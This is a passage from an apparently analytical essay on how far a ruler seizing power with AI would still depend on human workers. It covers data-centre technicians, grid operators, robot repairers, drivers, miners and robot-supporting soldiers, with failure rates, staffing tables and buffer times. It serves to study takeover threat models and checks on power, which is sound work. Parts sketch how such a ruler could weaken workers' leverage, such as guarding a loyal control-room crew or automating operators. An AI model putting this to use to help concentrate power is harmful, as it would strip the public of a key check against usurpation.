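A ruler could try to acquire the skills domestically by offering foreign engineers more than the $367,000 bonuses that Samsung's memory staff expect, or by building fabs and training people to run them. The United States is already trying to expand domestic chip making for other reasons. If it succeeds, more of the people a future American usurper would need would be subject to US law.

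## Data centres and power grids in operation

A ruler who could not get new chips would have to keep the old ones running. How long they lasted would depend on how often they failed and who was available to repair them. The chips would also need constant electricity, and losing the people who supply it could cause problems much sooner than losing the people who repair servers.

### How many people a data centre needs

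Most staffing figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Pitcock (2026), the author of *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, is a senior vice president of Oracle, which wants towns to welcome its data centres. He writes that an AI site typically has a workforce of more than a thousand, and Oracle expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across four states. Food & Water Watch, an environmental campaign group, estimates that as few as 23,000 people in the United States held a permanent data-centre job in 2024, or roughly 1.5 jobs per megawatt. It scaled up from Virginia, which had 5,050 megawatts of capacity, about a third of the national total.

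Most staff counts for individual sites are low. A typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia has about 50 full-time staff, half of them contractors, according to a state study quoted by the recruitment firm Classet. Latitude Media, an energy news site, lists 73 permanent jobs at a much larger building near Reno and about 300 planned for a $10 billion Meta campus in Indiana. Some AI campuses, however, are large enough to make Oracle's figure less surprising. At 1.5 jobs per megawatt, a 1,000-megawatt campus would employ 1,500 people.

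Even if the campaigners' estimate is too low by half, the American data-centre workforce would be about the size of the group that was ready to strike at Samsung. It includes guards and stock clerks as well as the technicians who repair servers and the engineers who maintain power and cooling. In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 63% of data-centre executives named a shortage of skilled workers as their main obstacle in hiring.

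Basic training is short, however. Oracle supports a 12-week course that prepares soldiers, veterans and their spouses to work as data-centre technicians. A ruler with a loyal army would therefore have plenty of recruits. But new technicians then learn from experienced colleagues, who might be on strike.

### What the technicians do

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft repairs failed network links. Software first writes a ticket. A technician then pulls out the transceiver, a plug-in part that sends and receives the signal, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical cable, which may contain eight or more fibres. If cleaning doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver and the cable, which can mean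 laying new fibre above the racks. If that fails too, the technician replaces the network card or the switch.

Most physical repairs take days, and technicians finish only the urgent ones within hours. Cloud companies can wait because they install more equipment than they need. A ruler who took over their data centres would inherit the spare equipment. Technicians also cause some of the faults they fix, since moving one cable can disturb those next to it.

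A cooling failure leaves much less time to respond. The trade publication DCD describes a Microsoft outage in which too few people were on site to restart the cooling units, so an automatic system shut down the servers to stop them overheating. DCD notes that Microsoft could have designed the system to restart the cooling instead. Facilities engineers may therefore hold a veto partly because nobody has yet written the software to restart cooling without them.

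### How often the hardware fails

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. TrendForce relayed an extrapolation from them that about 9% of AI chips would fail in a year. More recently, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Meta training job that used a larger cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The GPUs' main memory was the most common cause, at 22.9%, while faulty computing circuits caused 7.4%. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions.

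Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time training, because software usually found the faulty server and removed it from the job. Engineers had more trouble with arithmetic errors. They traced 37 interruptions to just seven servers, and some of those investigations took days.

Training can be interrupted without a chip being permanently lost. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can restart on the same hardware. A restart was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and for 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. That range is too wide to convert Meta's interruptions into a number of permanent losses.

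Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. Many errors cleared after a reset or a reboot, though one recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. The whole system went down eight times, never because of a GPU, so reliability figures for chips alone leave out much of what can stop a cluster. Networks caused three of the outages, file storage two, maintenance two and a tornado one.

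Software can make up for much of the missing repair work. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole job for ten minutes, the job would do useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the job into large groups of GPUs, so that when one group fails the others can keep running.

### A cluster that nobody repairs

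None of these operators left a cluster unrepaired for years, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what would happen. If a share s of the chips survives one year, and chips fail independently at a steady rate, the share still working after t years is

s^t

AI servers often hold eight chips. If one failed chip makes the whole server unusable, the share of servers still working is only s^(8t).

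The table uses three failure rates. The lowest and highest both come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The lowest is from Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* and covers only the best-cooled part of the machine, where over 95% of GPUs survived for three years. The highest, about 0.3 failures per GPU per year, is the whole-machine average used in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. That average includes many early units that failed unexpectedly and whose replacements lasted longer. The middle rate is the 9% from Llama 3 and treats every GPU or memory failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic.

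| Failure rate | Chips working after 1 year | Chips working after 3 years | Complete servers after 1 year | Complete servers after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-cooled part of Titan | 98% | 95% | 87% | 66% |
| Llama 3 extrapolation | 91% | 75% | 47% | 10% |
| Average for Titan | 74% | 41% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

Whether we count chips or servers matters as much as the failure rate. In the middle row, half the chips would still work after seven years, but half the servers would have lost at least one chip within 11 months. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft say that many services require hardware at full performance and take anything less offline. A ruler would want software that could use a server with only seven working chips, and writing it requires no physical labour.

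The calculation could still be too optimistic. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. If every one of those faults were permanent, between 54% and 78% of the hardware would be left after a year. Chips may also fail faster as they age. By the sixth year, survival in Titan's best-cooled section was above 90% in the lowest positions but only a little over 60% in the highest. However, Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. Amazon has technicians who maintain its servers, so this shows only how long chips can last with maintenance.

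Failures also cluster, as they did on Meta's seven bad servers, so more servers would stay intact than the table suggests. Even in the table's worst case, half the servers would still be intact after 15 weeks, slightly longer than Oracle's 12-week course. If a ruler could manage with half his machines, a strike by server technicians alone would probably cause no outage before he had trained even rough replacements. He would also start with some spare machines, since Cui and colleagues estimate that, to cover ordinary failures, a large cluster needs 5% to 20% more capacity than it uses.

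### Two years under the sea

Microsoft ran a data centre for two years with no technicians inside. In June 2018, *Project Natick* lowered a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container 117 feet to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen at normal pressure, held 864 standard servers in 12 racks, and used 240 kilowatts. Software monitored the servers for signs of failure, but nobody could open the vessel. Microsoft had planned for the vessel to operate for up to five years without maintenance, and raised it in July 2020.

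The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. TechRadar reports eight failures among 855 servers, just under 1%, which implies about 7.5% on land over the same two years. Microsoft believes the main reasons were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that there were no people to bump into the equipment. That fits what Hong and colleagues found about cables, though one vessel is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

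Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without maintenance, but modern AI hardware produces much more heat. Natick's 240 kilowatts, spread over 864 servers, came to about 280 watts each, whereas a single Nvidia GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). Liquid has to carry that heat away through pumps, pipes and joints inside the racks, and a nitrogen atmosphere would not fix a leak. AI servers also depend more on one another. Patel and Nishball found that the copper connections joining the chips in a GB200 rack were still not very reliable after extensive testing, although Nvidia has had time to improve them since that report in August 2025.

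A ruler also could not copy Natick after a strike had begun, because the vessel was sealed and filled before it went into the water. Microsoft has since ended the project, according to Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success*.

Engineers planning orbital data centres also expect AI hardware to need repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) specifies two to two and a half tonnes of spare parts for a one-megawatt cluster, plus a complete reserve unit with a tenth of the cluster's capacity. Robots would swap standard parts, and some would have to be able to rescue other robots. At a thousand times that size, the plan also includes warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

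### Robots in the server halls

Data-centre robots do a small but growing part of the technicians' work. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft built one robot that pushes cables aside and removes or inserts a transceiver, and another that cleans it. The cleaning robot inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and alerts a technician when it can't get a part clean. The robots could not lay new cable. The team ranked automation from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where no repair needs supervision. They placed their robots between levels 2 and 3 and thought a self-maintaining data centre was "many years away".

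In later experiments at Microsoft, one robot arm cleared the cables while a second inserted the transceiver. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, never managed to insert a plug in the October tests, but that is weak evidence about what a machine built for one kind of socket can do. The ruler's difficulty would be the variety of sockets. Hong and colleagues had most trouble with the many types of part and the dense cabling. A company could reduce the variety by ordering standard equipment, but only in new buildings.

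Meta has moved its robot trials into working data centres. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, published in September 2026, reports that Meta has tested two-armed robots on cable work at its Iowa campus for about a year, under human supervision, and that in Ohio a robotic arm on a wheeled lift reseats components. Workers complained that the robots spent too much time charging. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that the test robots are still slower than people, though robots that move racks and track stock already work at several sites. One worker thought a successful cable robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Meta replied that it needs more workers.

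If the worker is right, a fifth of the technicians in those roles could keep the data halls running, and the ruler could probably find that many without much trouble. Neither company has published how long its robots run between breakdowns or how often a person has to step in. Those figures would be more informative than a demonstration.

### Four groups of electricity workers

Natick had no technicians inside, but it drew its power from the Orkney grid, which people run. Four groups of workers keep a grid running. Control-room operators match generation to demand and decide which lines to switch on or off. Power-station crews run and maintain the generators. Line and substation workers repair the wires and transformers. Fuel suppliers provide coal, gas and uranium.

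The workforce figures below are for the United States and are rounded. The buffer times are rough judgements, because no country has deliberately let one of these groups leave to test the effect.

| Group | Approximate US workforce | Time to train a newcomer | Likely buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | 10,000 | Many months to two years | Minutes to a day |
| Power-station crews | 35,000 operators, plus maintenance staff | One to several years | Hours to days at large plants; weeks at many wind and solar farms |
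| Line and substation workers | 140,000 | Three to four years for a line worker | Days to weeks; less after a storm |
| Fuel suppliers | 40,000 in coal mining; more in oil and gas | Weeks for basic jobs, years for specialists | Days for gas; weeks or months for coal; a year or more for nuclear fuel |

Line workers take the longest to train and, together with substation workers, are the largest group apart from oil and gas workers. In calm weather, their absence would cause little trouble. Most of the grid would keep running, though each fault would cut power to another street or district. A ruler could tolerate that for some time if his data centres, barracks and ministries still had power. A bad storm would make their absence a serious problem within a day. Utilities bring in crews from other regions after storms, and a national strike would make those crews unavailable.

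Fuel suppliers' leverage depends on the kind of power station. Coal plants keep large piles of coal in the yard, and reactors refuel only every 18 months to two years. Gas comes continuously through pipelines, so the absence of gas workers would affect the power supply sooner, although operators run much of the gas network remotely.

A power grid might keep running for a while with nobody in the control room. Software already adjusts the output of some power stations every few seconds, and in much of the United States it sets new production levels every five minutes. Operators deal with events the software cannot handle, such as a large power station failing while a major line is out for repair. How long the grid would last without them therefore depends on how soon such an event happens. If, for illustration, these events happened at random and once every six hours on average, the grid would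 have a 37% chance of lasting six hours without operators and less than a 2% chance of lasting a day.

Better software could extend that buffer without any progress in robotics. Control-room work is done on screens and telephones, so it suits AI better than climbing a pole does. Grid companies have been cautious about handing it over because a mistake can cut power to millions of people. A ruler facing a walkout might accept that risk, since the walkout could also cause a blackout.

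### Living at the control centre

In spring 2020, grid companies gave priority to protecting control-room staff from Covid-19, because these workers were few, hard to replace at short notice and likely to infect one another in a shared room. The New York Independent System Operator, which runs the grid for a state of about 20 million people, had 37 employees live at its control centres, away from their families. Other grid companies made similar arrangements or prepared to.

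The team of 37 covered only one function. Line crews still drove out to make repairs, power stations still had their own staff, and engineers supported the control room from home. The company also chose a team large enough to work safely in shifts for weeks, so a desperate ruler might need fewer people for that function.

A ruler might also use this arrangement to protect a loyal crew, housing and feeding them behind a guarded fence where strikers could not talk to them. The 37 people in New York had agreed to stay and wanted the grid to work, so their example is no evidence of how well operators would perform under guard.

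### Robots on live wires

Robots also work on power lines, mostly as tools for a crew. In China, the state-owned State Grid uses robots, raised in the bucket of a lorry, to connect wires on live local lines. Once in place, a robot can strip the insulation and clamp the wires together with little help. People still drive the lorry, choose a safe position, raise the robot and watch it work. Other companies use remote-controlled machines to inspect high-voltage lines, or robotic arms to hold a live wire clear while line workers replace its supports.

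These robots do more to make dangerous work safer than to remove the need for people. They work best on standard jobs, on intact poles beside a road. After a storm, a crew may have to clear a fallen tree, set a new pole in mud and improvise with whatever parts fit. Lee expects somebody to remain on site for this kind of work.

Automatic switches save more labour because their work involves no climbing. On many local networks, they detect a fault, cut off the damaged section and reroute power to other customers, often within minutes. A crew still has to repair the broken wire. The switches lengthen the line workers' buffer, but each unrepaired fault leaves fewer routes for restoring power after the next one.

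### Generating power on site

An AI company can reduce its dependence on grid workers by building its own power station, but it would then need people to run the station. Deloitte found that data centres' job advertisements for power-plant operators had risen by just over 56%, and those for electrical technicians by more than 180%, partly because sites need staff for their own power equipment.

The new workforce can be small. According to Latitude Media, a combined-cycle gas plant, which burns gas and then uses the waste heat to make more electricity, needs about a third as many permanent staff as renewable generation of similar capacity. The ruler could choose these staff and watch them on his own site, and he would no longer depend on a public control room whose operators might sympathise with the opposition. He would still depend on the people who supply gas, and on the turbine makers'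 engineers for major repairs.

Solar panels with batteries would suit him better, even with more staff. They need no fuel, and a missed week of cleaning and inspection would reduce output only slightly, so the larger workforce would have less power to stop him by striking. But he would need a great deal of land and equipment in advance, and he would have to either install enough batteries to get through dark winter days or run fewer chips at night.

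On-site power would keep a data centre running, but a ruler's soldiers, water pumps, phone networks and chip suppliers would still depend on the public grid, as would the population he was trying to control. He might accept a long public blackout if he intended to rule through machines alone, but as long as he needed human workers and enforcers, he would have to keep their homes supplied. On-site power would give him more time to find new grid operators because his AI would keep running while he looked.

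### Who would be missed first

Across a whole country, the absence of control-room operators would cause problems soonest. At a single data centre, the absence of facilities engineers may cause problems even sooner if cooling stops and cannot restart by itself, but a ruler with many sites can move computing work elsewhere. The absence of server technicians would matter much later, and how soon the absence of line workers would matter depends on the weather.

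Even if a grid would fail soon after its operators stopped work, the outage might be short, because a ruler might be able to replace them. The United States has only about 10,000 operators. Retired operators or engineers with related experience might cover some shifts, and AI could help an inexperienced crew read the screens. Nobody outside the grid companies knows the minimum number of trained people needed to keep a large grid running, even poorly, because the companies staff it to run well. A ruler could estimate that number before acting by using the simulators on which the companies already train operators. To use the real controls, his crew would also need details of the local network and access to its systems, and the current operators would have a good chance of noticing the preparations.

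## Robot repair, transport and mining in operation

A ruler who wants to replace technicians, drivers and miners without depending on other people needs robots, and somebody has to build and repair them. Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI in April 2026 that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They found that output was doubling every six months but distrusted the trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The pace seems to have held so far. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, though most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

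### How fast factories could build robots

The supply of gears would limit humanoid production first. A humanoid's motors spin fast with little force, so its joints need precision gears, called reducers, to turn that speed into strength. The basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six reducers of one type and four of another. Manufacturers make about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year, so even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That design has simple hands, whereas Tesla's current robot has roughly 50 actuators, the parts that move its joints, in each hand. If most makers copied Tesla's robot, each humanoid might need three times as many reducers, which would make the robots best suited to repair work the slowest to produce.

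Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories. This takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although a Western company can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, so very capable AI might make it faster.

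Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills. The staffing range is based on battery and car plants and may be low. The robot maker Agility plans to employ 500 people at its Oregon factory, and at that density the new factories would employ nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière discount the comparison because large factories use labour more efficiently. Their range also leaves out the people who make the gears and motors.

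If assembly workers went on strike, the robots already in service would keep working, so a ruler would have time to train replacements. He would have less time if the people who repair the robots went on strike.

### How often robots break

Companies report their robots' working hours much more readily than their breakdowns. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one of the best-documented factory jobs. A Figure 02 humanoid loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in South Carolina, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It placed more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. That is about 25 weeks of such shifts, so roughly one robot was working at a time.

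Figure mentions "minimal hardware failures" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often because it packs joints, electronics and heat into a small space. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model. The company aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift. It doesn't say whether the robot met either target, although Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* presents the 99% as a result.

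Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours for its Digit robots at nine customers' sites, again without saying how many times they broke down. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in just over three days.

The clearest count of robot faults comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a research project that followed 96 robots through one day of learning to package phones. The robots had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours. Nineteen began in computers or networks, two involved a robot that wasn't ready, and nine were hardware faults in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors. The hardware fault rate was therefore one per 73 robot-hours. Half of the hardware faults lasted eight minutes or less, and the longest lasted 72 minutes.

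The day's 30 faults took up 8.3 robot-hours in total. All 96 robots also stopped for an hour while the operators, who reset the work area and judged whether each attempt had succeeded, were at lunch. That stopped about 96 robot-hours of work, more than eleven times the total lost to faults.

Figure's newer robots may be sturdier. Three of them sorted packages over 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. At one fault per 73 hours, a single robot would work for 200 hours without a fault about 7% of the time, and three robots working throughout would almost never do so. The result is therefore impressive if all three worked continuously, but much less so if they took turns. The job was also a company demonstration with easy, repetitive movements. However, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation*,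 a 2026 dissertation based on work with humanoids from four makers, reports that breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs repeatedly delayed experiments.

A robot can also stop being useful without breaking. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six humanoids working a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Four finished the shift, one could not manage the shelf-stocking, and one walked out of the shop after it could not get round a full rubbish bin. Chinese garment factories avoid such failures by giving each robot one narrow task at one machine. In *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026), the head of a firm that supplies these factories says humanoids still cannot run an entire production flow without people.

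### Amazon's million robots

Amazon probably has the largest robot fleet in commercial use. According to GeekWire, it has about a million robots alongside roughly 1.2 million warehouse workers. Most of the robots do simple, standard jobs such as carrying shelves across a flat floor, so they ought to need less attention than humanoids, but they still need a good deal. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse, in Louisiana, requires 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Jackie Underberg, one of its engineering directors, expected the company to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians as it had. When Fortune (2024) visited a new warehouse in Tennessee, the tour started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that was down.

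Nobody outside Amazon can work out how many robots each technician looks after, because the company's filings don't report maintenance or recovery labour separately, as BTW Media points out. People sometimes cite a figure of 700,000 retrained employees instead. GeekWire describes these employees as trained for maintenance and technical roles, but Amazon's own wording covers many kinds of training.

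### Mechanics for a million humanoids

A rough estimate of the repair staff for a fleet of humanoids is

**technicians = (robots × hours worked per day × technician hours per fault) ÷ (hours between faults × repair hours per technician per day)**

Suppose a ruler has a million robots that each work 20 hours a day. The other four hours are for charging and cooling, two of the limits on continuous work that *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes. A technician who spends 35 hours a week on repairs averages five hours a day. The first row of the table uses the hardware fault rate from the 96-robot run, and the other two assume robots ten and a hundred times as reliable. Half an hour per fault might be enough if all the robots are in one building. Four hours allows for driving to a robot elsewhere.

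| Hours between faults | Faults per day | Technicians, at half an hour per fault | Technicians, at four hours per fault | Half the robots out of action without repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 274,000 | 27,400 | 219,000 | After 2.5 days |
| 730 | 27,400 | 2,740 | 21,900 | After 25 days |
| 7,300 | 2,740 | 274 | 2,190 | After 8 months |

The last column gives the technicians' buffer time, assuming the ruler can manage with half his robots. It also assumes that faults occur at random and that a faulty robot stays out of action until a technician comes. This last assumption is too pessimistic for the first row, since many of the faults in the 96-robot run were over within minutes. But the run lasted only a day, so it can't show how fast joints and gears wear out over months.

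The robots would still save the ruler a lot of labour. The Chinese maker UBTech said in January 2026 that its latest humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for 140 hours a week would replace two people on 35-hour weeks. A million robots would replace two million workers, and even in the table's worst case they would need only 219,000 technicians. The ruler would depend on about a ninth as many people, but if those technicians stopped work, he might notice the effects within a week.

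Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation leaves out repairs, and at one fault per 73 hours, the robot would have about 14 faults in that time.

### When robots could repair robots

The ruler could stop relying on human repair workers by having robots repair one another. How soon this would be possible depends partly on whether software or hardware is what limits robots, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. Lee worries that parts such as elbow motors would wear out, however many robots the factories could make. If Cotra is right that software is the limit, better software would let robots put less strain on their own parts and diagnose faults in other robots.

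Binder sides with Cotra. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch. He argues that if a human mind can do skilled work through such crude equipment, AI could too. His examples are good evidence about tool use but weaker evidence about durability, because people maintain the arms and hooks.

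The breakdown records partly support each side. In the 96-robot run, computers and networks caused twice as many faults as hardware did, and better software could prevent or clear many of the computer and network faults. The forearm problem in Figure's robot is the kind Lee has in mind. Fixing it took a redesign that removed the cables from the wrist, and making the old robot more intelligent would not have solved it.

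Robots do very little repair work so far. Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues had written *Maintenance automation* (2025) by January 2022, and they knew of no practical system that could do maintenance by itself. Software often diagnosed the fault, but a person usually fixed it, and robots mostly inspected places that people could not reach. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes a more capable machine, with two arms that take apart industrial electronics not designed for robots to open. The machine checks its work with force sensors and cameras, and a person can take over by remote control.

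People still travel to repair broken humanoid robots. In September 2026, the Japanese company GMO introduced a van that brings an engineer to them (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*). The van can also carry replacement robots, according to Euronews' *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026). Repairs can wait while a replacement is working, so a ruler who bought spare robots could go longer without human repairers.

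Robots that make repairs slowly could still keep a fleet running. A robot that took ten hours per repair and broke down every 73 hours would repair seven others between its own breakdowns. The share of faults that robots can't fix matters far more than repair speed. At one fault every 73 hours, a robot working 20 hours a day would have 100 faults a year. If other robots could fix 99% of those faults and nobody fixed the rest, only about 37% of the fleet would still be working after a year. If the robots were ten times as reliable, about 90% would be.

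Robots that can repair each other still need spare parts. Forethought expects that no single robot will be able to copy itself and that self-replication would require a whole set of factories making parts for one another. While those factories still need people, repair robots can keep the fleet running only until the spare parts run out, or a little longer if they strip machines beyond repair.

None of these sources gives a date for self-repair. Robots' recent progress on precision tasks suggests that they could swap a battery or a whole forearm within a few years, especially if makers design the parts to unplug. Diagnosing intermittent faults will probably take longer to automate, and a ruler would have to leave such work to a few human experts.

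### Driverless vehicles and their helpers

Driverless taxis have gone further than humanoid robots in replacing people on a complicated job. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

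A ruler could ignore the regulator but would still have the same trouble with the roads. Closed streets and police cars blocking the road, which are rare on an ordinary day, are common during a coup.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote workers in unclear situations. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, some of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so about 350 could staff the whole operation. A ruler could find that many, and because they work at screens, AI might replace them before long. But their buffer time is short. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late and some cars blocked junctions.

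Other staff clean, charge and repair the cars and collect any that get stuck. Driverless lorries need the same support, plus people to load them, and are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's maker. The technology works best on long motorway journeys, so people still drive the more difficult first and last few miles.

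Railways and ports are easier to automate because their owners control who and what comes in. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains across north-western Australia since 2019, and staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, monitor them. At automated container terminals such as those in Rotterdam and Qingdao, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the yard, and operators in a control room help with difficult lifts. Track crews still repair the rails, mechanics fix the cranes, and dockworkers fasten and release most of the rods that hold containers in place on deck.

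### Mines with few drivers

Open-cast mines are among the most automated workplaces. A haul lorry follows the same private road all day, with no pedestrians and few surprises, and at several Australian iron-ore mines most of the lorries have no driver. Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine, which opened in 2022, uses driverless lorries, drills and trains. The company planned for it to produce 43 million tonnes of ore a year with about 600 permanent staff, or roughly 72,000 tonnes per person.

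Those who remain mostly keep the machines working. They replace engines, weld cracked buckets and change tyres taller than a person. Crews also prepare the explosives and look after power, water and roads, and others run the camp where everyone sleeps. Underground mines are harder to automate because the tunnels are cramped, the rock moves and radio signals carry badly.

Binder thinks that mining could not hold back an automated economy for long, since it accounts for only about 1% of output and even large increases in its costs would hardly slow growth. That argument applies if copper becomes more expensive, but not if a ruler can't get any. By Marshall's reasoning, a small share of costs can even strengthen workers' position if nobody can do without what they produce. Miners' main weakness is that a ruler can replace their output with stockpiled metals, which keep indefinitely, or with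 imports if foreign governments allow them. In 2025 the Chinese government, not the country's miners, decided to restrict exports of rare-earth metals, which makers of robot motors need for magnets.

### The last 1% in many places

Lee points out that the last 1% of the work is scattered over many places, which strongly affects how many people a ruler would still need.

Suppose an economy has 10,000 sites with 100 workers each, a million people in all, and machines take over 99% of the work. If people could do the remaining 1% from one place, 10,000 of them would be enough. But if each site must have one person present at all hours, it needs about five people to cover the shifts, or 50,000 across all sites. Raising the machines' share to 99.9% wouldn't reduce that number, because each site would still need someone present at all hours.

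Far fewer people are needed if the work can wait. If a fault can be left for a day and a travelling pair can look after 20 sites, the whole country needs only 500 pairs, or 1,000 people. Cotra once suggested that number, and Lee thought it far too low. Which of them is right depends a good deal on buffer times. A ruler could lengthen these by giving every site spare machines and a month's supplies, and could then send crews when convenient.

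He could also move some of the work to one place. Rio Tinto's staff in Perth can deal with a train far out in the desert from their desks, and in principle a person could steer a repair robot the same way. With remote control, people don't have to be on site for any job that a machine there can physically do. But it also puts a few hundred controllers in one building, where a single walkout can halt the whole network.

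Binder argues instead that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people displaced by machines from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He is writing about growth, but his argument also matters to a ruler. The economy would still stop if everyone doing that last task refused to work, but many unemployed people would be available to replace them, if they were willing to move to where the work was.

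### Last to leave and easy to replace

The table gives rough judgements about what would happen if a whole group stopped work in a country with far more automation than today but without self-sufficient AI.

| Workers | What people would still do | Buffer time | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot technicians | Diagnose odd faults and rebuild worn parts | Days to months | Weeks for simple swaps; a year or more for the experts |
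| Remote helpers for vehicles | Answer questions in confusing situations | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Lorry drivers and loaders | Load, unload and reach awkward places | Days for food and fuel | Days for the most urgent loads; many months for the whole trade |
| Dockworkers and port mechanics | Fasten containers and mend cranes | Days to weeks | Weeks |
| Mine mechanics | Repair heavy machines at remote sites | Months, with stockpiles | Months, or less with imports |

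Loaders, drivers and mine mechanics may be among the last people to be replaced by machines, but most of them could do little to stop a power seizure by refusing to work. They are numerous and widely scattered, and a stoppage at one mine or depot barely affects the rest. The ruler also doesn't have to restore everything they do. The United States has roughly two million drivers of heavy lorries. If a tenth of them could carry the food, fuel and parts he cared about most, he could survive a strike by the other nine-tenths, though the rest of the country would go short. He would need even fewer drivers if he used soldiers and driverless lorries on the main roads. A strike by all the drivers could halt a country within days, but two million people who mostly work alone would find it hard to sustain one.

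Robot technicians, by contrast, gain leverage as the ruler replaces everyone else. A strike by them would have little effect while robots do little useful work. Once a million robots are loading his lorries and maintaining his power stations, a strike could stop much of that work within days or weeks, and he would already have dismissed the people who used to do it. The few technicians who understand the unusual faults would be the hardest to replace, and many of them would probably work for the robots' maker, possibly in another country.

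## Armed forces and police: how many people stand behind the machines

Enforcers make people obey, which robots that carry ore or stock shelves don't do. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how much of the enforcers' job machines can do. Ground robots there are low vehicles on wheels or tracks, and soldiers steer most of them from screens, often miles away.

### What Ukraine's ground robots do

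Between January and November 2026, Ukrainian ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The robots took ammunition, food and water to forward positions and brought back the wounded. They completed 31,769 missions in November, more than four times as many as in January.

Ground robots do much less fighting than supply work. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. Supply robots drive the same routes repeatedly, while every assault is different.

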